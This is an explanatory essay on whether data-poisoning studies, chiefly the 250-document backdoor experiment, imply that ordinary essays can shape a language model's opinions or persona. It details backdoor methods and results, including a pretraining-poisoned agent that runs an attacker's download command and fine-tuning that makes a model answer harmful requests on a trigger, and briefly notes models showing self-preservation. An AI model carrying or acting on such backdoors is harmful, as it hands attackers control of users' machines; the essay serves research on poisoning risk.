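# Do few-document data poisoning results apply to persuasive and persona-shaping writing?

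## The question and the background it needs

Data poisoning means placing documents in an AI model's training data to change how the model behaves. Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are open to it because their developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of that text, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic (the company that develops Claude), the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They found that only 250 documents could plant a hidden response in models of every size they trained, up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that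 make up a model).

The experiment planted a response of gibberish that appeared only after a special phrase, which is different from planting an opinion. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that a prolific author or a patient propagandist could move a model's opinions by publishing a similar number of documents, even though an essayist who publishes once a week writes 250 pieces in under five years.

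### Who draws the inference and who doubts it

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) makes this inference most plainly. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, audited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training text, for state propaganda. It cites the October 2025 study as evidence that 250 malicious documents can compromise the answers of very large and capable models, but omits that every compromised answer depended on a special phrase. The study's largest model also had only 13 billion parameters, which is modest by now, while the model DFRLab itself probed had 405 billion. DFRLab then counts roughly 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, and concludes that they will almost certainly skew later models' responses on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The conclusion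 may still be right, because DFRLab also argues that there is little non-Russian reporting on some of these subjects. That argument concerns the propaganda's share of the available text, not whether 250 documents are enough.

Some of the early coverage was more careful. Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune, kept the word "backdoor". Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025) explained the role of the special phrase, then asked whether gibberish or lies would be easier to force, and left the question open. One Hackaday reader looked forward to a hundred or so people filling pages for AI crawlers with the idea that all snakes are good, and suggested moving on to stock market advice if that worked.

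In its announcement, Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors" and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. Its examples of more complex behaviours are planting flaws in the code a model writes and bypassing its safety guardrails, which earlier researchers had found harder to achieve than gibberish. UK AISI describes the work similarly narrowly, as the same backdoor attack on models of four sizes. Neither organisation makes any claim about a model's opinions.

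People hoped to influence models through ordinary writing before the experiment was run. According to The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, the economist Tyler Cowen announced that he had begun to think of himself as writing for AI, partly to increase his influence and partly to teach the systems about things he cares about. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern warns in *You Should Write More Online* that people who stop publishing erase their values and preferences from future models. Neither argument depends on 250 documents, or any other specific number, being enough to influence a model.

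Scott Alexander is more doubtful. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, he imagines writing a good argument for atheism and asks whether models trained on it would become more likely to be atheists. He expects companies to settle such a sensitive matter themselves in the later stages of training. If they did not, and a model took a weighted average of everything in its training text, the volume of religious writing would overwhelm his essay. If a future superintelligence instead thought the question through for itself, it would soon be past anything he could add. The software engineer Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, agrees that writing to shape the personality of future AIs is pointless, but he still writes with models in mind so that they will pass his ideas on to human readers.

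Neither Alexander nor Goedecke mentions the 250-document study. Its planted documents made up less than two millionths of the largest model's training text and still had their effect, which seems to contradict Alexander's image of a drop in the ocean. But his weighted average describes how a model might settle a question that many documents answer, and the experimenters did not test their models on such a question.

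At least one person who has tried to shape models through prose has relied on volume. Aaron Silverbook, in *Silicon Morality Plays*, released 5,000 AI-generated novels that retell familiar plots with a benevolent AI character. In an earlier progress report, he described the method as "dilution of pollution". This plan makes little sense if a few hundred documents are enough to shape a model. However, Silverbook also wrote that he did not really expect a planned successor, a billion tokens of stories about a benevolent helper, to work.

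### From documents to behaviour

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model works through a huge text corpus. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token which did come next would have been more probable. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is for a document of tokens x₁, x₂, … the sum

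−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of France is", that token adds about 0.69 to the loss (in natural logarithms). At 0.99 it adds about 0.01, so training has little left to correct.

The bar in the formula means that the model always learns what text to expect given the text before it. Nothing in the procedure labels a sentence as true or its author as sincere, although the surrounding words often indicate whether they are. The model learns a claim together with the context in which it appeared. Gwern's *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* gives the example of the Harry Potter novels. Models have learned a great deal from them, including how wizards travel by the Floo Network, but chatbots don't recommend it to users who are late for work.

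A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase or feature, called the trigger. In Anthropic's study, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. A model trained on enough of these documents produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

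After pretraining, a model simply continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing a page of exam problems. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, train it on judgements about which of two answers is better, and use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that score well. These stages produce much of the model's persona, which is the stable character, values and manner it shows by default.

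The answer depends partly on how far post-training overrides what a model learned from its corpus. Alexander expects post-training to dominate, and Gwern suspects that it perhaps instils a persona too strong for untargeted text to override. Anthropic lists designing attacks that survive post-training among the difficulties an attacker still faces. It chose gibberish as its test behaviour partly because researchers can measure it on a pretrained model with no further training, so the headline figure of 250 documents describes models before they become assistants. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, a press article, offers some evidence on the other side. It reports that the company attributes some unsafe behaviour in its models mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If Anthropic is right, a large body of prose with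 no trigger phrase, written by a great many authors over decades, can have effects that later training does not remove.

### Count and share

The poison count is the number of planted documents, and the poison share is the fraction of the training text that they make up. In the 250-document experiment, the same count gave different shares because the researchers trained larger models on more text, at 20 tokens per parameter. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent, about a twentieth as much, of the 260 billion used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model needed no more planted documents than the smaller one, although it would have needed about 5,400 to match the effect of 250 in the smaller one if share had determined the outcome.

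Share can also mean planted text as a fraction of all the text on the same subject, which is probably the more useful measure for persuasive writing. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 documents on a local method of building fences and ten million on the existence of God, and that 250 of the documents on each subject are planted essays, all of the same length. The two sets of essays are an equal share of the whole corpus, but they make up 25 per cent of the documents on fences and 0.0025 per cent of those on the existence of God. Gwern writes that his guide to writing for language models is probably a nontrivial percentage of everything online about that exact topic. Few authors on religion or politics could say the same of their work.

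Documents are harder to count for real authors than for experimenters. Goedecke points out that models are trained on far more discussion of a popular post than on the post itself. A single essay that many people quote and argue over may lead to hundreds of documents, some of which will disagree with it.

### Reporting, asserting and acting

Suppose an essayist has argued for years that towns should stop requiring builders to provide parking. A model reports her view if a user asks what she thinks about parking and it answers correctly. It asserts the view by default if a user who has never heard of her asks whether a town should keep its parking rules and it says no. It acts on the view if a user asks for a draft zoning code without mentioning parking and it leaves the requirement out.

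People who talk of getting their ideas "into" a model often mean only that it can report them. Alexander notes that GPT sometimes refers him to his own past blog posts when he asks about a subject that interests him. This makes his work easier to find but doesn't show that the model shares his conclusions. Goedecke gives an example that goes beyond reporting. GPT-5 calls coordination work "glue work", a term Tanya Reilly popularised in a talk, even though the user is asking about the work, not Reilly's opinion of it. But the term is a handy label for something that had no settled name, and the model can adopt it without rejecting a rival opinion.

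A report can also reach users without the model being trained on it, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article that ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters, with himself first. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Although the title refers to training data, so short a delay suggests that the chatbots found the article through search, since developers do not retrain their models overnight. DFRLab notes that a developer can block an offending site from search when the model answers, but it sees no remedy short of a full retrain for text the model has already been trained on.

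People disagree about whether language models can have beliefs. In the discussion under Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten, one participant holds that a model will "be" an atheist whenever it takes itself to be continuing an atheist's text, and another compares it to an improvising actor who changes his character's convictions when the director asks. In a reply about conduct rather than speech, a participant argues that an AI agent doing research for a company has to decide, in effect, whether the researcher it is playing would stop work on the Sabbath to pray, and that either way, something in it functions as a belief. Experiments can use a narrower definition, under which a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim and uses it across differently worded questions without being instructed to. By this definition, a single agreeable answer is weak evidence of belief, and a correct summary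 of an author's position is not evidence of it at all.

### Two differences between an essay and a backdoor

An ordinary essay has no trigger. The town-planning essayist wants the model to favour her view when strangers ask about parking, however they phrase the question, and they will use common words that appear throughout the corpus. Changing a model's default beliefs or persona through such prose is diffuse shaping. It targets the model's normal behaviour, which a backdoor leaves unchanged.

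There is also abundant contrary text for her essays, meaning text that trains a model to respond differently in the same context. Planning manuals, council minutes and other people's essays also discuss parking, and many of them contain different views. Anthropic's trigger phrase had almost no contrary text, because the billions of other tokens in the corpus were unrelated to whether gibberish should follow it. One Hackaday reader argued that training on unrelated inputs will not displace a response tied to an input that occurs nowhere else.

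## The 250-document experiment and its successors

Souly and colleagues tested whether unrelated text dilutes a backdoor by training models from scratch on the same numbers of poisoned documents mixed into different amounts of other text. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained every size on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination with three random seeds (the starting values that make one training run differ from the next), which produced 72 models.

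### Measuring gibberish

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text from the Pile, a public training dataset, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish. The opening text differed between documents, so the model could predict the gibberish only from the trigger.

To find out whether the backdoor had taken hold, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages that were not in its training data, once with the trigger at the end of the passage and once without. They then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so for a continuation of T tokens it is

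exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ).

A model that chose evenly among 20 tokens at every position would have a perplexity of 20. Fluent prose has low perplexity because most words are fairly predictable from the preceding ones. Random tokens have high perplexity. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text was noticeably degraded.

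Making a model produce gibberish is an easy goal for an attacker because the model only has to stop writing coherently after the trigger, without learning any particular output. Souly and colleagues also class gibberish among the trivial cases of a backdoor.

Models of all four sizes acquired the backdoor when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. By the end of training on 250, the trigger raised their perplexity by more than 200.

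The charts that Anthropic published with its announcement show that results varied less across the four model sizes with 500 poisoned documents than with 250, so "near-constant" describes the 500-document runs better. With 500, perplexity after the trigger rose steeply in all four sizes between about 20 and 55 per cent of the way through training, and the curves largely overlap. With 250, the 2-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish a little before the halfway point. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, was the slowest to learn, although the poison was the largest share of its training text. It began to produce gibberish only about three quarters of the way through, and its final increase in perplexity was roughly half that of the others.

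The curves for the two largest models stay flat until the models have trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then climb. The runs with 100 documents may have stopped just short of success. Souly and colleagues tested no count between 100 and 250, so although 250 was the smallest number that worked in their experiment, a smaller number might also work.

The larger models had more parameters as well as more text, which complicates the comparison between sizes. Bowen and colleagues had earlier found that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. If so, a large model's faster learning could offset the dilution of the poison, making the count look constant even though dilution had a real effect. The runs on half and double the usual text help separate the two effects, because they change the size of the corpus but not the model. In the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity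 began to climb after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in all three corpora, so a fourfold difference in dilution made little difference to the count. Souly and colleagues allow that model size may have contributed to the constant count over the full twentyfold range.

An attacker doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because developers usually enlarge the model and the corpus together. But the experimenters put the poisoned documents into the corpus themselves, and an attacker would have to find a way to get them in. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examine whether text planted in online discussions survives web crawling and filtering, and conclude that this route is feasible.

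### Switching from English to German

To test whether the result depended on gibberish, Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor in Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter open model whose developers published copies saved during training. The trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. Each poisoned passage was in English up to the trigger, and the next 300 tokens were translated into German. This behavior is more specific than producing random tokens, since the model has to keep writing sensibly in another language.

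The researchers resumed Pythia's training from a checkpoint saved halfway through and continued for 300 steps, varying the share of poisoned passages from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack success rate was the percentage of triggered prompts on which the model changed language. Models trained on the same number of poisoned passages had similar success rates, even though those with a lower poisoned share had also trained on far more clean text.

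The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned passages in total when the researchers packed more of them into the same training batch. Each batch held 1,024 passages, and training adjusted the model's parameters once per batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned text, so poisoned passages in one batch have less effect than the same number spread out. A real attacker's web documents would be spread thinly, so the exception probably matters little in practice.

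In another test, the researchers took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and just before the end, and trained each on a few batches of only poisoned text. The attack reached a high success rate on all three after four batches, regardless of how much clean text they had already been trained on. Four batches contain about 4,000 passages, many more than 250. The researchers claim that the number of poisoned passages needed stays constant as the corpus grows, but that number still depends on the behaviour and on how the poison is delivered.

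The researchers then continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they could not explain the pattern from three cases. Training on unrelated text therefore weakens a backdoor once there are no more poisoned documents, but when poisoned documents are scattered through the whole corpus, the model keeps training on new ones until the end.

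### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which uses far less data than pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when the requests contained a trigger. The training sets mixed these poisoned examples with ordinary harmless instructions and with harmful requests that lacked the trigger, which the model was meant to refuse. As the total grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate hardly changed.

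The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. This model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did, and the researchers could not determine why because OpenAI does not publish how the service works. The amount of clean data again made little difference. They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the German backdoor, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers. In all three, the success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest set and less than 0.1 per cent of the largest.

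The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, had a much larger effect than a hundredfold increase in clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80 per cent fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning rate sixteenfold. The developer chooses this rate, and an outside attacker would not know it.

The behaviour being trained matters too. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to take a hidden harmful action. They too found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but in 161 runs the attack never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

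### The fitted trends

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues fit equations to their results by symbolic regression, in which a computer searches through combinations of simple mathematical operations for a formula that matches the data. For the Llama runs, with β poisoned examples in a training set of n examples, the search returned

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, so the factor containing n approaches 1 and the success rate approaches 86 per cent. Each additional poisoned example therefore reduces the effect of training set size. Under the equation, a success rate of 80 per cent requires about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The required number grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n.

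The equation for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo has the same shape:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β).

As printed, the formula predicts 80 per cent success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, whereas the runs needed 50 to 90. Rounding may explain the gap, since using 0.94 instead of 0.9 would give 54 to 63, but the printed formula is clearly too coarse to predict exact counts.

For Pythia the search found an equation without n:

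attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β).

This gives 90 per cent success when β is 4. The researchers define β as the number of poisoned samples, but here it apparently counts poisoned batches, since the saved copies of Pythia needed four batches.

Souly and colleagues warn that many other functions behave similarly over the range they studied, and that the search can produce a different equation if a few data points are added or removed, or if it may use different mathematical operations. The fine-tuning equations are based on sets of at most 100,000 examples, and the Pythia equation is based on a single model. The equations also count all clean text alike in the total n, so they cannot predict what happens when some of that text contradicts the poison.

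### What the clean data contained

In these experiments, nearly all the added clean data was unrelated to the backdoor. For the models trained from scratch, it was more of the ordinary corpus, which almost never contains the trigger. For Llama, it was harmless instructions with ordinary answers. The Llama examples closest to opposing the backdoor were refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. The researchers always included as many of these refusals as poisoned examples, so the number of refusals stayed the same when the training set grew a hundredfold around a fixed number of poisoned examples.

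The German backdoor differs slightly because its clean data, up to 100,000 English questions with English answers, reinforced the habit of answering in English. But none of these examples contained the trigger, so the model could learn both the habit and the exception. Contrary text would have shown the trigger followed by a normal response, and the researchers didn't add any in these experiments.

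The kind of clean data can matter even among examples without a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), clean examples of the same kind as the poison helped a model learn a planted persona, but general instruction data did not.

One experiment in Souly and colleagues' appendices did use examples of the opposite behaviour. They took two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned the German backdoor, one from 90 poisoned examples among 10,000 and the other from 180, and fine-tuned them further on German questions with English answers. This simulated safety training, with German representing harmful behaviour. Between 50 and 100 of these examples sharply weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more cut its success rate to below 30 per cent, but not to zero. In the poisoned Pythia model, 2,000 such examples brought the success rate almost to zero, whether or not the researchers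 had first trained the model to follow instructions.

When the researchers put all of Llama's poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with harmless, unrelated instructions alone, the success rate also fell to nearly zero, but only after about 100,000 examples. This suggests that a small amount of opposing text can counteract poisoning better than a large amount of unrelated text.

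The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the two set-ups used different models, planted behaviours and training settings. The researchers report no test in which GPT-3.5-turbo received 100 unrelated examples after the poison, which would have been the natural control. They add that OpenAI's service probably changes only a small number of a model's parameters, which may have made that backdoor easier to remove than one from pretraining. The German questions apparently did not include the trigger, so they countered the behaviour in general rather than its link to the trigger.

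Even so, an ordinary essay has more in common with this experiment than with the 250-document one. Text that favours parking requirements is directly relevant to how a model should answer questions about parking, as the English answers were to the choice of language. In a real corpus, though, the opposing text would be mixed with the essays rather than all coming after them, and Souly and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

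### Trillions of tokens

Developers now train models on far more text than the 260 billion tokens in the largest of these runs. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of open French-English models, provides some evidence at a more realistic scale. Its developers trained models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and planted two harmless triggers, one to switch the output from English to French and the other to switch it to German. Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned samples, each of which appeared only once in training.

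The triggers worked on 89.6 to 91.2 per cent of test documents in the smallest model and on at least 98 per cent in the two larger ones. A model can therefore learn a rare trigger among trillions of tokens of unrelated text. But the developers used about a hundred times as many samples as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents and report no runs with fewer, so the results don't show whether a few hundred would have been enough.

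### A harder behaviour that must survive post-training

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data, and whether backdoors from pretraining survive post-training, the stages that turn a model into an assistant. In an earlier study, Zhang and colleagues planted four kinds of behaviour by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. The gibberish backdoor survived post-training, but the one for bypassing safety training mostly did not.

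Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) take up both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1 per cent was poison. They then post-trained each model on clean data to make it a command-line agent, which carries out a user's requests by issuing commands to a computer. The planted behaviour was issuing a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. This would give the attacker control of the user's machine, whereas gibberish only makes a model temporarily useless.

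The team compared two triggers. The first was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The second was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker's help.

They also compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some demonstrated the behaviour in chat transcripts where a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the harmful command, while others described it in ordinary technical prose that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact. The second kind draws on synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers further train a model on machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim.

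Descriptive poison worked much better than demonstrations. After all the post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model with descriptive poison produced the command on 92.7 per cent of prompts with the file-path trigger, against 3.2 per cent with demonstrations. For the rare string, the figures were 10.5 per cent and zero. A prompt counted as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, on the reasoning that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. In a single attempt, the same model with descriptive poison produced the command 50.9 per cent of the time for file paths and 1.8 per cent for the rare string.

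The table shows Hu and colleagues' results for descriptive poison at each stage of training. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, averaged over three runs. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
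| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

The rates are mostly low after pretraining, when the model has not yet learned the chat format used in the tests. They rise once fine-tuning teaches that format, and the later stages change them only a little, so a clean post-training pipeline did not remove this backdoor. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the post-training data taught general instruction-following, safe answers and command-line skills, but not what to do when the trigger appears. The result is therefore compatible with that of Souly and colleagues, who weakened their backdoors with examples chosen to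 oppose the planted behaviour.

The rates also rise with model size, even though models of all three sizes were trained on the same corpus with the same poison. This supports the idea that larger models learn more from a given amount of poison, or keep more of it through post-training. These rates are averages, and individual runs vary widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the final rates in the three runs ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent.

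Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a model only a pattern of response, which later chat training easily overwrites, while descriptions teach it something like a belief, which it can apply in formats it has never seen. If they are right, prose about how a model behaves can influence its behaviour, which is the most encouraging result in these experiments for people who hope to shape models by writing. But the difference may have other causes. The demonstrations were deliberately put in chat formats other than the one the finished agent would use, and the descriptive documents came in a wider range of styles.

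The file-path trigger is also closer to ordinary writing than a rare symbol is. In the 4-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning, its success rate was 92.2 per cent on paths that had appeared in the poison and 92.0 per cent on paths that had not, so the model had learned to respond to a category of input and not just to particular strings. But the poisoned models almost never produced the command after post-training when the trigger was absent, so their normal behaviour stayed as it was.

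### Smaller doses of the harder backdoor

At a 0.1 per cent share, the poison came to about 100 million tokens, which is roughly 500,000 short documents or 50,000 essays of 2,000 tokens each. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of descriptive poison, but ran each setting only once because of the cost.

In the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, the success rate after all post-training fell from 20.0 per cent in the full-dose run to 0.8 per cent with 50,000 documents, and was 1.4 per cent with 2,500. The researchers attribute the slight rise at the lowest dose to chance. At 1.4 per cent, the command appeared for 14 of 1,000 prompts, each tried 32 times, and in only about one attempt in 1,400 overall. It never appeared without the trigger, so a very weak trace of the backdoor probably survived.

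Hu and colleagues made five runs with 250 documents, together covering all three model sizes and both triggers. The success rate was zero in every run after each stage of post-training. Their documents were much shorter than Souly and colleagues', averaging about 200 tokens compared with 1,680, so the two results don't contradict each other. Their 2,500-document runs are a fairer comparison, with about 500,000 poisoned tokens against 420,000 in the earlier experiment. That earlier experiment reliably made pretrained models produce gibberish, but a similar amount of text had almost no effect when the aim was an exact command that had to survive post-training. Both the behaviour and the training stages differ, so the runs don't show which difference explains the gap.

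They also do not show whether the count or the share of poisoned documents determines success for this harder behaviour. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the final success rate was 0.6 per cent in the smallest model, 20.8 per cent in the middle one and 0.8 per cent in the largest. The corpora in these three runs held 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, so the poison share fell as the models grew, but success neither stayed constant with the count nor fell steadily with the share. The middle model's success rate was also higher than in any of the three runs of the same size with the full 0.1 per cent of poison. Because each of these three figures comes from a single run and the results vary so much, they support only the rough conclusion that a few hundred documents were too few.

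Hu and colleagues note another limit, that their planted behaviour was a fixed string. They leave open whether poison can durably plant a behaviour that the model must adapt to each situation, such as inserting a different flaw into each program it edits. A model that had absorbed an essayist's opinion about parking would similarly have to express it in new words each time and apply it to towns that none of her essays mentioned.

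## Why a rare trigger lets a fixed number of documents suffice

The loss that pretraining reduces suggests why unrelated text did so little to protect the models in these experiments. Suppose that only two continuations ever follow a certain context in the corpus. The planted response follows it in k planted documents, and a different response follows it in m contrary documents. If the model gives the planted response a probability of p, these documents together add

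−k log p − m log(1 − p)

to the loss. The sum is smallest when

p = k/(k + m).

A model that fits its training text perfectly therefore gives the planted response a probability equal to the fraction of documents with that context that contain the response. Adding any number of documents without that context does not change this probability.

### A worked example

If one in 100,000 documents in a corpus of 300 million discusses parking rules and favours keeping them, m is 3,000. An essayist's 250 pieces against the rules then make up 7.7 per cent of the documents on the question. In a corpus of 15 million documents with the same mix, m is 150 and her pieces make up 62.5 per cent. She would have to write 5,000 pieces to reach that share in the larger corpus. If the 250 documents instead contain a nonsense trigger that occurs nowhere else, m is zero and the planted response has a probability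 of 100 per cent in both corpora.

These inputs are illustrative, although the larger corpus is about twenty times the size of the smaller one, as with the largest and smallest standard corpora in the 250-document experiment. The example also assumes that parking comes up at the same rate in both corpora. If a developer enlarged the corpus by adding only computer code, m would stay at 150 and the essays would keep their share.

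A model that picked its answers at random according to these probabilities would oppose the parking rules in 7.7 per cent of conversations, or about one in 13. A model that always gave its most probable answer would never oppose them. For the second model, it also matters whether the contrary documents agree with each other. If the 3,000 documents were spread evenly over 15 different positions, each position would have 200, and the essayist's 250 would be the largest group.

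The same calculation gives very different results for four contexts in which someone might want to influence a model. The table assumes 250 planted documents in each context, and the rates of contrary text are again illustrative.

| Context | Contrary documents | Planted response, 15 million documents | Planted response, 300 million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonsense trigger | None | 100% | 100% |
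| A newly coined term or little-known name | 1 in 15 million | 99.6% | 92.6% |
| A disputed public question | 1 in 100,000 | 62.5% | 7.7% |
| A model's general manner | 1 in 10 | 0.02% | 0.0008% |

A new term behaves almost like a trigger because its inventor has written most of the text that contains it. That advantage shrinks if the term catches on, since other people will use it in their own ways. It is also limited to contexts where the term appears. If the essayist coins a word for parking spaces that stand empty all year, 250 documents may well determine how a model defines the word, but a user who asks whether a town should keep its parking rules won't have used it. Some subjects on the real web have nearly as little written about them as a new term does, and a few hundred documents could be a large share of the text on those subjects.

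A model's general manner is at the other extreme because almost every document shows some way of speaking. One in ten is a guess at the share of text that resembles a conversation or an explanation. If the model learned its manner only from text about AI assistants, m would be far smaller, so the result depends heavily on which documents count as the same context for the model.

### Why one document is not enough

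With m at zero, the formula gives 100 per cent even for a single planted document, yet Souly and colleagues had no success with 100. The formula describes a model that has fitted its text perfectly, whereas a real model learns in small steps and starts from the habit of continuing text normally. A simple repair is to count that habit as a further a documents on the contrary side:

p = k/(k + m + a).

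If *a* were 100, then 250 documents with a rare trigger would give 71 per cent, and a single one would give 1 per cent. The constant-count result means that *a* hardly grows as the developer adds unrelated text. The repaired formula is still crude because it rises fastest at the start, whereas the measured curves stayed flat and then rose steeply.

An older experiment on models that match images with captions suggests that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs grows a little with the size of the dataset. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), 300 poisoned examples worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75 examples, the attack worked in datasets of up to a million but weakened at two and three million. Dilution by clean data may therefore be easy to miss when an attacker plants more examples than the minimum.

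Research on memorisation poses a larger difficulty. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into training corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They randomly chose how many copies of each text to insert, from none to 256, and trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each corpus. Models memorised a text less well from the same number of copies when the corpus was larger. The researchers conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. They also found that models can forget inserted text if it stops appearing partway through training.

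Little in either corpus contradicted the details of an invented biography, so by the counting model the extra 400 billion tokens should have made no difference. One possible explanation is that the opening words of a biography resemble those of many others, which continue differently, whereas a nonsense trigger resembles nothing else in the corpus. The models also trained for much longer, which left more time for forgetting. The 500-billion-token corpus was roughly 22 times the Chinchilla-optimal size for the smaller model, while Souly and colleagues never went beyond twice the optimal size. Repeating a passage exactly is also harder than producing gibberish. No experiment has yet shown which of these differences is responsible, so the claim that unrelated text does not weaken a planted response is safest for rare triggers and simple behaviours.

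### What proofs about simpler models add

Mathematicians can prove more about models that are much simpler than a language model. A linear classifier, for instance, multiplies each feature of its input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label by the sign of the total. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in such a classifier if it is strong enough, meaning that its feature values are large enough. Their condition on the strength r is

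r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)),

where n is the number of training examples, R is the size of the largest clean example and C is a training setting. The remaining symbol, τ, limits how far any clean example overlaps with the poisoned one, in the sense of pointing in the same direction.

If the poisoned example lies in a direction where clean data has no component, τ can shrink to zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C. This does not depend on n, so the attacker needs the same strength for a thousand clean examples as for a billion. This case corresponds to a trigger with no contrary text. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the poisoned classifier then treats clean inputs exactly as an unpoisoned one would. If there is any overlap, which corresponds to a subject that other people discuss, the required strength grows in proportion to n. But their attacker can make one example as strong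 as the condition requires, and an essayist has no comparable way to give a single essay as much influence as thousands.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) reaches a compatible conclusion by bounding a poisoned model's errors. A backdoor works best when the trigger moves inputs far from the clean data, in the direction where clean examples become sparse fastest.

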